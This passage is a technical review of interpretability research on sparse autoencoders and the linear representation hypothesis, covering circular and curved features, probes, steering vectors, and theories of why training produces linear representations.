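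These cases make discovery a more promising use for SAEs than detection, but they don't show that SAEs are generally better at it than simpler methods. A fair test would count how many true and previously unknown findings each method produces for the same amount of work, including the work of training the SAE.

The effect of model size also depends on what the researcher wants to find. A flaw in a dataset is in the text itself, so Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could find it with an SAE on a small open model before a developer uses the data on a larger one. Finding an unexpected concept inside the larger model requires an SAE for that model, which needs more latents and more training compute because the model is larger.

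## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim, and where does it fail?

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) has several versions, with different implications for linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. The best-supported version is that language models represent some features as directions, but developers can't use it to predict which features of the next model will be linear. A stronger version, that models represent all features as directions, would allow that prediction. It is false as stated, because models place the days of the week on a circle, for example, and character counts on a twisting curve. Most known exceptions still occupy only a few dimensions. Linear tools can often read these features, but adding one fixed vector usually can't change them correctly.

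### Some features or all of them

Elhage and colleagues popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 with the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

The original claim doesn't specify how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" them are.

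Smith argues that much work on SAEs assumes the strong form and also assumes that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If both were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely, and an auditor could check every feature for danger. But a model could have a direction for something like the counter in a program's loop, which has no obvious meaning in terms of the text. A model could also have an ability without a direction for it. For example, a chess program may move knights correctly because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves, even though no activation encodes the rule.

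### Reading, steering and word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by a linear representation of a concept such as male versus female:

- In the subspace form, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point the same way.
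- In the measurement form, a linear probe can read the concept.
- In the intervention form, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They prove that these forms are connected at the model's last layer. There the model has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

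λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If every male–female difference is a positive multiple of one direction g, these log-odds are a positive multiple of λ·g. A linear probe with weights g computes λ·g, so the subspace form implies the measurement form.

To steer gender without side effects, we need a vector v with v·g > 0 and v·g′ = 0, where g is the gender probe and g′ is the probe for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French. Suppose g = (1, 0) and g′ = (1, 1). Adding g to the activation raises both the gender and language readings by 1. Adding v = (1, −1) also raises the gender reading by 1 but leaves the language reading unchanged. The angle between the probe g and the steering vector v is 45°.

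Park and colleagues connect the two by measuring angles differently. They replace the ordinary dot product a·b with a "causal inner product" a·(Mb), where the matrix M makes independent concepts perpendicular. In the example, M can have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Then Mg′ = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g, and Mg = (1, −1), so multiplying by M turns the probe's direction g into the steering vector v. They estimate M from the model's word vectors, assuming that a random word's value for one concept reveals little about its value for an independent one.

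In experiments on LLaMA-2, researchers found directions for gender, translation and several other concepts, but not for the relation between a part and a whole. Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found them practically everywhere, even where they should not occur. One reason is that random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

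The theory also has a narrow scope. It originally covered only concepts that have opposites, which excludes concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, later extended it to concepts such as whether the output is about an animal. But the proofs still cover only the last layer, while probes and steering vectors usually work best in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six properties, including sycophancy and truthfulness, in which both tools worked best at layer 15 of 28.

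### Which representations count as the same

The ordinary dot product between word vectors has no special status at the last layer, because the model's predictions don't determine it. Multiplying every word vector γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every final activation λ by the inverse of A's transpose generally changes the angles between word vectors, but it leaves each product λ·γ(y), and therefore the predictions, the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to put activations and words into one shared space.

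*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that versions of the hypothesis differ in which changes to the activation coordinates they treat as harmless. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while probe weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The steering vector and the probe weights were identical before the change, but now point in different directions.

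The probe still reads truth after the change of coordinates, but it no longer has the same direction as the steering vector. SAE training may also favour a different dictionary after the change. The old dictionary vectors can be transformed along with the activations, but stretching some coordinates gives those coordinates more weight in the reconstruction error.

Yao and colleagues give an example from refusal research, in which other researchers added a refusal vector to activations and, separately, removed everything along its direction. The vector's length affects the first intervention but not the second. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported both as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but say they concern different mathematical objects.

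How much this matters depends on which part of the model is being studied. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys, and one can stretch the queries in one direction and compensate in the keys without changing any output, so the angles among the queries alone are arbitrary. That particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, where most probes and steering vectors operate.

### What a testable claim must name

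The weak form is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A model represents the feature linearly at that layer if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average over the data of loss(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε.

Here h is the activation, y is the feature's correct value, and ε is the largest average error that the researcher will accept.

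This condition concerns formation, which means that the model computes the feature in a linearly readable form. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation from use, which a researcher tests by editing the representation and checking that the output changes as it should if the feature had the new value. For example, Marks and Tegmark's two truth probes for LLaMA-2-13B were about equally accurate at classifying statements as true or false, but edits based on one probe changed the model's output more effectively than edits based on the other.

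Conclusions about linear structure can reverse when the test data changes. The GloVe word vectors reportedly solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" on earlier tests, but their accuracy was below 30% on a larger and more varied set.

How well a linear probe works also depends on which feature it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a GPT model trained on sequences of moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Linear probes scored 99% when trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, but only 62% to 75% when trained to tell black discs from white ones. On their own, the lower scores could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

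Arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. If the model stores m and t along two separate directions, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with black discs at two opposite corners and white discs at the other two. No straight line separates the black corners from the white ones, and the best line classifies three of the four correctly. A small neural network could read the colour from the same activations.

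Legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, so representing ownership is much more useful for predicting them than representing colour. A researcher who tested only positions with black to move would have found that colour was linear too, because colour and ownership then coincide. Steering results can be ambiguous in the same way, since a vector that turns an opponent's disc into the player's own makes it black on black's turn and white on white's. An SAE trained on this model would probably have latents for ownership, and someone looking for a "black disc" latent might find none.

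### Days and months on a circle

In Othello, a better choice of feature restored linearity, but other features seem to need more than one dimension however they are described. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) sets a strict test for these. A feature passes only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude together fill a plane, but they fail the test because they are roughly independent. Dog breeds fail because only one is active at a time.

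"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for candidate multidimensional features by grouping SAE latents whose dictionary vectors point in similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

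A linear probe can read a position on such a circle with two outputs, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. A single yes-or-no probe can also pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one day on the circle from the other six. But it can't use the circle to separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because those three are not next to one another.

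Steering is harder because a fixed vector can push every day towards Friday but can't move each day to the next one. That requires a rotation, which moves each day by a different vector. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round, going from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), while going from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point outside the circle that is still nearer to Thursday than to any other day. The one-day steps over the whole week average to zero because they lead back to the start, so the usual difference of means produces no steering vector.

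An SAE could cover the plane with a few latents, but it would need more than one active to represent most days of the week. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty therefore favours many latents spread over the circle, which a user may mistake for separate features.

### Forming a circle without calculating on it

Engels and colleagues reported from intervention experiments that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for problems such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model has a circle of months at the word "August". But it combines "six" and "August" at the last token, around layer 18, and no circle reliably appears there until layers 22 to 25. The model adds 6 to 8, the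 number for August, to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the activation from one prompt into another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Across all the tests with months, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it normally answers these questions correctly. Copying in the other direction made the model complete an addition prompt with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

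The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They tested different models, and changing the month on the circle at the input could change the number the model then adds. Feucht and colleagues show that a model can contain a circle without doing its arithmetic by moving around it. An intervention at the input would not reveal this.

The model stores the sum on several other circles, again not on a single line. Their periods include 2, 5 and 10, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. To steer the model, Feucht and colleagues measured the current position on each circle and added the vector that would move it to the target position. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July". The method shifted the answers towards the intended targets for days, months and hours, but only after they enlarged the circles tenfold.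 They take the need for this enlargement as a sign that these features alone may not fully determine what later layers do.

### Numbers and character counts on curves

A spiral combines a circle with a straight line. Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A linear probe along the spiral's axis can read roughly how large a number is, and two more outputs can read the angle. Steering along the axis changes the size but not the angle. If the spiral turns once every ten numbers, a vector that moves 14 up to the level of 17 keeps the angle for a final digit of 4, so the result matches neither number. An SAE would probably divide the spiral among latents for ranges of numbers or for particular digits.

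The most detailed study of a curved feature is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, the model must track how many characters the line already contains. A linear probe after the first layer predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation among them, even though the probe's score would normally suggest a single direction for the count. A good linear probe therefore shows that a feature can be read linearly, but not that the model stores it along a line.

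Gurnee and colleagues explain that if the model represented 150 character counts along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest counts would need enormous activations. A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct while their vectors stay similar in length. It also lets an attention head rotate the character counts to align with the line width, at a small offset, so that the head responds when the line of text is nearly full. Near the output, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

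The researchers changed the count from 42 to another value by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for the new count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The difference between the two averages depends on both counts, so no single vector increases the count by one character everywhere on the curve.

The study also used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, which found ten latents for the count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Two or three are active at a time, and combining them reconstructs the curve closely. But the crosscoder splits the model's single quantity into ten overlapping ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on interpretation. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found latents with similar ranges in openly available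 models, but their automatically generated labels often failed to describe their role in counting.

### Position stored as magnitude

A feature represented as a circle, spiral or curve still occupies a few dimensions of its own. Lee and colleagues cite an exception that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Gated recurrent units, networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a single vector, can store a token's position by magnitude, so the representations of different positions form concentric layers, like an onion.

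Suppose a sequence has two tokens, each either A or B, and the network stores both along the same direction, with A as +1 and B as −1 for the first token, and A as +0.1 and B as −0.1 for the second. The four sequences AA, AB, BA and BB then have the values 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. A linear probe can read the first token from the sign, but it can't read the second, because no single threshold separates the values for A (1.1 and −0.9) from those for B (0.9 and −1.1).

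Adding 0.2 along one direction changes the second token from B to A, while adding 2 along the same direction changes the first token. The strength of the vector therefore determines which token changes, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis it should determine only how much a feature changes. An SAE might find a latent for this direction, but a label based on when the latent is active would not show which token changes, because that depends on how strongly the latent is active. So far this evidence comes from recurrent networks, and most current language models are transformers.

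### Relations with no linear map

Another kind of exception concerns relations between things, such as a country and its capital. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, which tested whether one linear map connects the two for every pair:

h(object) = W h(subject) + b.

Such a map exists for relations whose members often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital. Merullo and colleagues found none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well.

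A probe might still detect a particular executive's name once the model has retrieved it. But a researcher couldn't use one linear map to read the name from the company's activation at an earlier layer, and adding one fixed steering vector couldn't turn each company's activation into its chief executive's. An SAE could have separate latents for the company and the executive without showing how the model gets from one to the other. This result is weaker evidence against linearity than the circles are, because the researchers only failed to find a linear map and didn't identify an alternative shape.

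### A broader linear account

Engels and colleagues don't regard their circles as a refutation of everything linear. They split the hypothesis into two claims, that each feature lies along a single line and that an activation is a sum of a few active features. The circles contradict only the first. Their revised version is

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day on its circle, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the activation. Different features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. Yao and colleagues agree that circles are compatible with linearity in this sense, since an invertible linear map turns a plane into another plane just as it turns a line into another line.

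*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from an older form of the idea, the "linear subspace hypothesis" that all the information about a concept lies in some linear subspace. The paper found that deleting such a subspace removed most of the information about whether a verb is singular or plural.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes a different extension to account for order, which a plain sum of concept vectors can't record. If each number has one vector, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. The paper's account combines a vector for each item's content with a vector for its role, such as first place or grammatical subject, and adds up the combinations. Giving every combination of item and position its own unrelated vector would also record order, but would take an enormous number of vectors for words in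 sentences.

A linear probe can recover the content of any one role, and Zhang and McCoy built probes from this formula that performed about as well as trained ones. Replacing "actor" with "chef" corresponds to adding one fixed vector when the word is the subject and a different fixed vector when it is the object. They also show that SAEs can follow from the formula. On simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained more than 60% of the variance in activations from three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. These sentences all had the same structure, so the result doesn't establish that the formula applies to ordinary text.

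Probes change little under the broader account and only need more outputs. Steering needs a vector that depends on the current activation, and SAE users have to find groups of latents that belong together. Every feature lies in some subspace, even if that subspace is the whole activation space, so the account is informative only if the subspaces are small and interfere little with one another. It also doesn't easily cover the onion, where different positions share the same directions, or the relations with no known linear map.

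### What each version licenses

The weak form gives a developer good reason to try linear tools on a new model. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, geographical location and much else, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-2 70B. But finding a direction for sentiment is little evidence that there is one for deception. Smith has since said that he meant only that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples, and that his original wording may have claimed more.

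If the strong form were true, developers could rely on it for future models. Any feature that no linear probe could find would be absent from the model, and a good enough SAE would list everything the model represents. The circles and curves show that not all features are linear. The vast majority still could be, but nobody can test that without a list of the features. Smith later wrote that he should have said the strong form is wrong, rather than that it could be. In his view, explaining how a model understands a concept by pointing to a feature for it only raises the question of how the model understands the feature.

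Park and colleagues' theorems support stronger conclusions than either form of the hypothesis, but only at the last layer and for concepts that meet their definitions. Under those conditions, the theorems guarantee that a concept with a consistent direction across word pairs also has a linear probe, and they specify which vector would steer the concept without side effects.

A claim in the form Lee and colleagues propose gives a developer firm grounds for using a tool only in the setting where someone has tested it, not on another layer, another kind of text or the next model. They contrast this with physics, where the universe doesn't change while researchers gather evidence about it. To extend the claim to an untested model, a developer needs either a measured trend across models, such as Wu and Wei's for probe error, or an explanation of why training makes features linear.

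## Why would training produce linear representations?

Researchers have traced linear representations to the transformer's architecture, to the objective of predicting the next token, and to regularities in the training text. These explanations are compatible, and each has some support. The architecture lets models of any size use directions with little computation. The effect of the text depends on how often particular things occur together in it, which can differ from one model's training data to the next. None of the explanations yet shows why linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers, because the mathematical proofs cover only the last layer.

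### A direction is cheap to use

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes linear representations the "natural format" for a neural network. When a layer multiplies an activation by a matrix, it takes the dot product of the activation with each row. If a feature lies along a single direction, the layer can detect it with one row of weights.

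The residual stream also preserves the feature between layers. Suppose d has length 1 and the stream has no component along d until layer 5 adds 2d. The next ten layers add vectors whose dot products with d sum to 0.1. A later layer that takes the dot product of the stream with d gets 2.1, which is close to the 2 that layer 5 added.

Information stored in a nonlinear format takes more computation to use. In the Othello model, a disc's colour is the product of its ownership and whose turn it is, so the model would have to multiply the two in a feedforward network before a matrix could use colour. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can store information in nonlinear formats and recover it over several layers. Their intuition is that this is generally inefficient, but they don't prove it.

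In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to turn the argument into a theorem. Suppose a later part of the model computes w·h from an activation h, and the result must be the same whenever a feature has the same value. Two activations that share that value can then differ only at right angles to w, so the relevant information lies in the same subspace regardless of the rest of the text. The proof is sound, but it assumes that a linear function can recover the feature, which is most of what needs explaining. The researchers also note that the theorem may not cover features that affect only which tokens the model attends to, because attention compares two activations.

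Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on a form of arithmetic with 97 possible answers, and replaced its usual linear output with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs with different random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in an ordered circle, and the linear probe worked too. So without a linear output, the model sometimes learned a linear format but could also solve the task without one.

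The contrast with an ordinary transformer is partly true by definition. A linear output layer is itself a linear classifier, so if a model with one answers 95% of problems correctly, a linear classifier can get 95% from its final activations. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about features in earlier layers, or about features other than the answer.

Showing that a transformer can use linear subspaces is easier than showing that training will lead it to do so. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer that keeps grammatical categories in separate low-dimensional subspaces, but does not explain how standard training would produce something similar.

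If the architectural explanation is right, linear formats will still take little computation to use in larger transformers, because the residual stream and matrix multiplications work the same way at every size. That doesn't imply probe error will fall as models grow. A deeper model also has more layers in which to decode nonlinear formats, so it may use more of them.

### From log-odds to a fixed shift

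The objective-based explanation starts at the output. As before, λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the model's vector for a possible next word y. Because the output is a softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), the log-odds of y against a reference word r are

log [p(y) / p(r)] = λ·(γ(y) − γ(r)).

If changing one thing in the text, such as the gender of the person it describes, moves the final activation from λ to λ + δ, the log-odds change by δ·(γ(y) − γ(r)). This change doesn't depend on λ, so the same shift δ always has the same effect on the log-odds.

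The reverse also holds under a mild condition. Suppose that changing the gender alters the log-odds of each word y by a fixed amount c(y), whatever the rest of the text says. Then

δ·(γ(y) − γ(r)) = c(y) for every word y.

A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, while δ, the shift in the final activation, has only a few thousand entries. If the word differences span the whole space, these equations have at most one solution, so a fixed change in log-odds requires the same δ in every text.

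For a two-dimensional example, let "king" be the reference word, with γ(queen) − γ(king) = (2, 0) and γ(roi) − γ(king) = (0, 2), where "roi" is French for "king". If changing the gender raises the log-odds of "queen" relative to "king" by 3 and doesn't change those of "roi", then δ, the change in λ, must be (1.5, 0), whatever the initial value of λ.

The assumption that c(y) is the same in every context often fails for real text. Making the main character a woman may raise the odds of "queen" in a story about a royal family, but it should barely change them in a description of a chess game.

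### What gradient descent adds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies a simplified model of language in which every token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. The preceding text determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

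Their first result resembles the derivation above but concerns the word vectors. If a concept has the same log-odds in every text that leaves it open, differences such as queen − king and woman − man are parallel, apart from components that those texts don't constrain. This condition holds when the concepts are independent of one another.

The second result doesn't need matching log-odds. It relies on texts that settle the concept, which make some words impossible. If the text has established that the ruler is a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero in this simplified language. A softmax can't output exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the two words further apart. For one pair of words, with v = γ(queen) − γ(king), the simplified loss is

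exp(−v·f₁) + exp(v·f₀),

where f₁ is the final activation when the text has settled on "female" and f₀ is the one for "male". Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of f₁ to v and subtracts a multiple of f₀. The difference between "woman" and "man" receives pushes along the same two vectors. As both differences grow, their random starting values matter less and less, and in the limit they point the same way.

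This proof covers only a small part of next-token prediction. It applies to texts that determine the value of one concept and no others, and it holds f₁ and f₀ fixed. When the activations are also trained, the proof requires starting vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Jiang and colleagues also assume that every combination of concepts has its own token.

Their simulations suggest that some of these conditions are unnecessary. With three to seven concepts, the word differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, where 1 means exactly parallel. Linear structure also appeared when some contexts were missing from training and when they replaced gradient descent with Adam, a common optimiser. In LLaMA-2 7B, the shift between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with word pairs for similar translation concepts than with word pairs for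 other concepts, but the alignment was weaker than in the simulations.

The simulated model has no layers, only one trainable vector for each context and each token. Jiang and colleagues therefore conclude that linear structure isn't specific to an architecture. That seems too strong, because their proofs depend on a softmax over dot products, and the linear output layer is an architectural choice. When Saurez and colleagues replaced that layer, linear structure became optional.

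### Whether longer training helps

Jiang and colleagues' second result implies that the directions for a concept become closer to parallel as training continues. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, reach a less reassuring conclusion from a different simplified network, whose inputs vary in two concepts, such as shape and colour. They measure the difference between squares and circles once among red objects and once among blue ones, and call the cosine similarity of these two differences α. If α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours.

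For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, they prove that α ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they depend on shape alone. ν_y measures the same for the targets the network learns to predict. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If the targets depend on shape and colour only separately, as labels that people design often do, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1. Next-token targets are noisier than such labels, because each is a single sample from a range of possible words.

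Under conditions that Yang and colleagues consider typical, α rises above its final value during training and then falls back. Longer training could therefore make a concept less linear, although with very small starting weights the fall may come too late to matter. Jiang and colleagues' theory has no such fall. The two theories use different losses and different kinds of data, and neither is close enough to a real language model to show whether longer training would make concepts less linear there.

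Yang and colleagues also found that adding layers to a linear network moves α in the last layer towards the value set by the targets, so depth makes concepts more linear only if the targets are more linear than the inputs. In networks with ReLU, α depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. Yang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why functions similar to ReLU work well in next-token prediction, where developers can't design clean targets.

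These theories don't imply that larger models will be more linear in general. A larger model predicts text better, so its log-odds should be closer to those in real text. This should make the shift in activation steadier for a concept that changes the odds by a similar amount in every context, but the shift has to vary if the concept's effect depends on context, as gender's does in the royal and chess examples.

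### How word statistics produce parallel differences

Whether a concept changes the log-odds by a steady amount depends on the training text. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain why the change might be steady. They study older models, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In their theory, the dot product of two word vectors approximates the logarithm of a ratio: how often the words occur together, divided by how often they would by chance.

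They describe each word by a list of attributes, such as male or female and royal or not, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The effects then multiply, so their logarithms add:

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] = (gender term) + (royalty term) + …

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Replacing "king" with "queen" as word i changes only the gender term. This change depends on j but not on whether word i is royal, so replacing "man" with "woman" produces the same change. Because the vectors have to reproduce these numbers, queen − king equals woman − man.

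Real attributes are not fully independent, but the result seems to hold without perfect independence. In simulations with random noise, analogies still held after the researchers deleted 85% of the vocabulary. They also held after the researchers removed direct co-occurrences between the paired words, such as "king" with "man" and "queen" with "woman". On Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

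This complements the derivation from the softmax. In the training text, some differences in log-probability stay the same across many words. A model that computes logits from dot products represents these differences as parallel vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a similar connection for simplified next-token models, in which concepts emerge as the main directions of variation in the training statistics.

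The same approach can explain some nonlinear features. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), symmetries in how often words occur together cause models to represent months in a circle and years along a smooth line. If so, the circles come from patterns in the text rather than from a failure of training to find a linear format, and a larger model trained on similar text should have them too.

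### Rare facts and the frequency threshold

The finding that only common relations have a linear map is also the most direct evidence about the role of training data in real language models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested two dozen factual relations. For each, they used eight examples to estimate the map from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the final activation that produces the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model switched to the answer for a different subject.

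The edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds applied throughout training, at checkpoints from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, so relations that passed them early were usually linear by that stage of training.

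OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. In the training data, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model recalls these facts.

The correlation between co-occurrence and successful edits was 0.82. It was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59), so the pairing itself seems to matter. But Merullo and colleagues only observed these frequencies and didn't vary them. Models also answer questions about frequent pairs more accurately, so frequency might make a relation linear only by helping the model learn it better.

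This is compatible with Korchinski and colleagues' removal experiment, in which analogies survived without the direct co-occurrences, because the two studies test different things. For "king" and "queen" to differ in the same way as "man" and "woman", each word only has to appear in the right kinds of context. To retrieve "Paris" from "France", however, the model must have learned that particular fact, and texts that mention both are the obvious place to learn it.

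If frequency is a cause, training on more text should make more relations linear, since more pairs will pass the threshold. Larger models may also have lower thresholds, judging by the two OLMo models, but Merullo and colleagues studied only three models and don't draw a conclusion about size. The safety concern is that a model might learn a dangerous fact from a few documents and recall it without a linear map. Extending this concern to properties such as deception is a guess, because the study covered only factual relations.

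### Proofs for the last layer, evidence from the middle

The softmax derivation works because the final activation λ is multiplied directly by the word vectors. An activation halfway through the network still has many nonlinear layers ahead of it, so the proof doesn't apply there. Lee and colleagues identify this as a gap between theory and experiment. Probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Linear probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the network. In the Othello model, the accurate probe for disc ownership read the fourth of seven layers. By contrast, the nonlinear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey came most often from the last layer.

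One possible bridge is that linear structure at the end implies linear structure earlier. Researchers who decode middle layers with the model's output matrix have found that the activations there can be misaligned with it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They correct for this by fitting a matrix A and an offset b so that Ah + b approximates the final activation λ. If the approximation is good, a probe g that works on the final activation gives

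g·λ ≈ g·(Ah + b) = (Aᵀg)·h + g·b,

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. This is a linear probe on the middle activation h, with weights Aᵀg. It could explain why middle layers have linear structure at all, but not why theirs is clearer.

Another explanation is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next word. Whether a statement is true may matter little for predicting the word that follows it, so that information could fade in the late layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises supporting work by Skean and colleagues, in which representations from intermediate layers consistently did better than those from the final layer across 32 tasks, by up to 16%. The pattern also appeared in Mamba, which is not a transformer, so attention can't fully explain it. Lee and colleagues point out that specialisation in the last layers explains why middle layers are more useful, but not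 why their features are more linear.

They also mention an earlier suggestion by Henighan and Olah, which they call largely speculative, that networks tend to retrieve information with little computation. This fits the architectural explanation. A feature in the middle of the network may be useful to many later layers, so a format that each can read with one matrix multiplication saves more computation there than at the end.

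In Yang and colleagues' theory of deep linear networks, α changes steadily in one direction from the first layer to the last. This matched DINOv3, an image model in which shape became more linear layer by layer, but it doesn't match the peak in the middle layers found in language models.

Their work on nonlinearities may give a small part of the answer. They prove that in very wide two-layer networks, functions such as ReLU can't make a positive α larger and generally make it smaller. When they removed the nonlinearity from the feedforward network just before the final activation in Google's Gemma 4 E2B, directions for all 18 translation concepts became more consistent across word pairs, and linear probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average. But earlier layers contain nonlinearities too, so nonlinearities can't by themselves explain why the decline comes late.

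### What should persist in larger models

The additive residual stream and the softmax over dot products don't depend on model size. As long as developers keep both, larger models should still be able to use directions with little computation, and steady changes in log-odds should still correspond to steady shifts in the final activations. These causes favour linear representations in general, but they don't guarantee that any particular feature will be represented linearly.

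The effects of the training data and objective are less dependable. Changing the mix of training text also changes which facts occur together often enough for the model to represent them linearly. Reinforcement learning keeps the softmax but rewards the model for something other than matching human text, so the log-odds no longer have to follow the statistics of that text, which made them regular.

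Experiments could separate these causes by removing one at a time. A language model with an ordinary residual stream but a nonlinear output would show how much the output layer matters. If the representations in its middle layers were still as linear as usual, the softmax would not be needed to explain them. Saurez and colleagues have made this change, but only in a two-layer arithmetic model. The opposite test would keep the linear output and remove the additive stream. Gated recurrent units come close to this, because they rescale the vector they carry forward instead of only adding to it. They are also the networks that store a token's position by magnitude. But they differ from transformers in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

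Frequency would be the easiest cause to test. A researcher could invent facts, insert some into the training text 50 times each and others 5,000 times each, and train until the model recalled both kinds equally well. If only the frequent facts had a linear map, frequency would matter beyond helping the model learn the facts.

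## How many features can a layer hold and still be read linearly?

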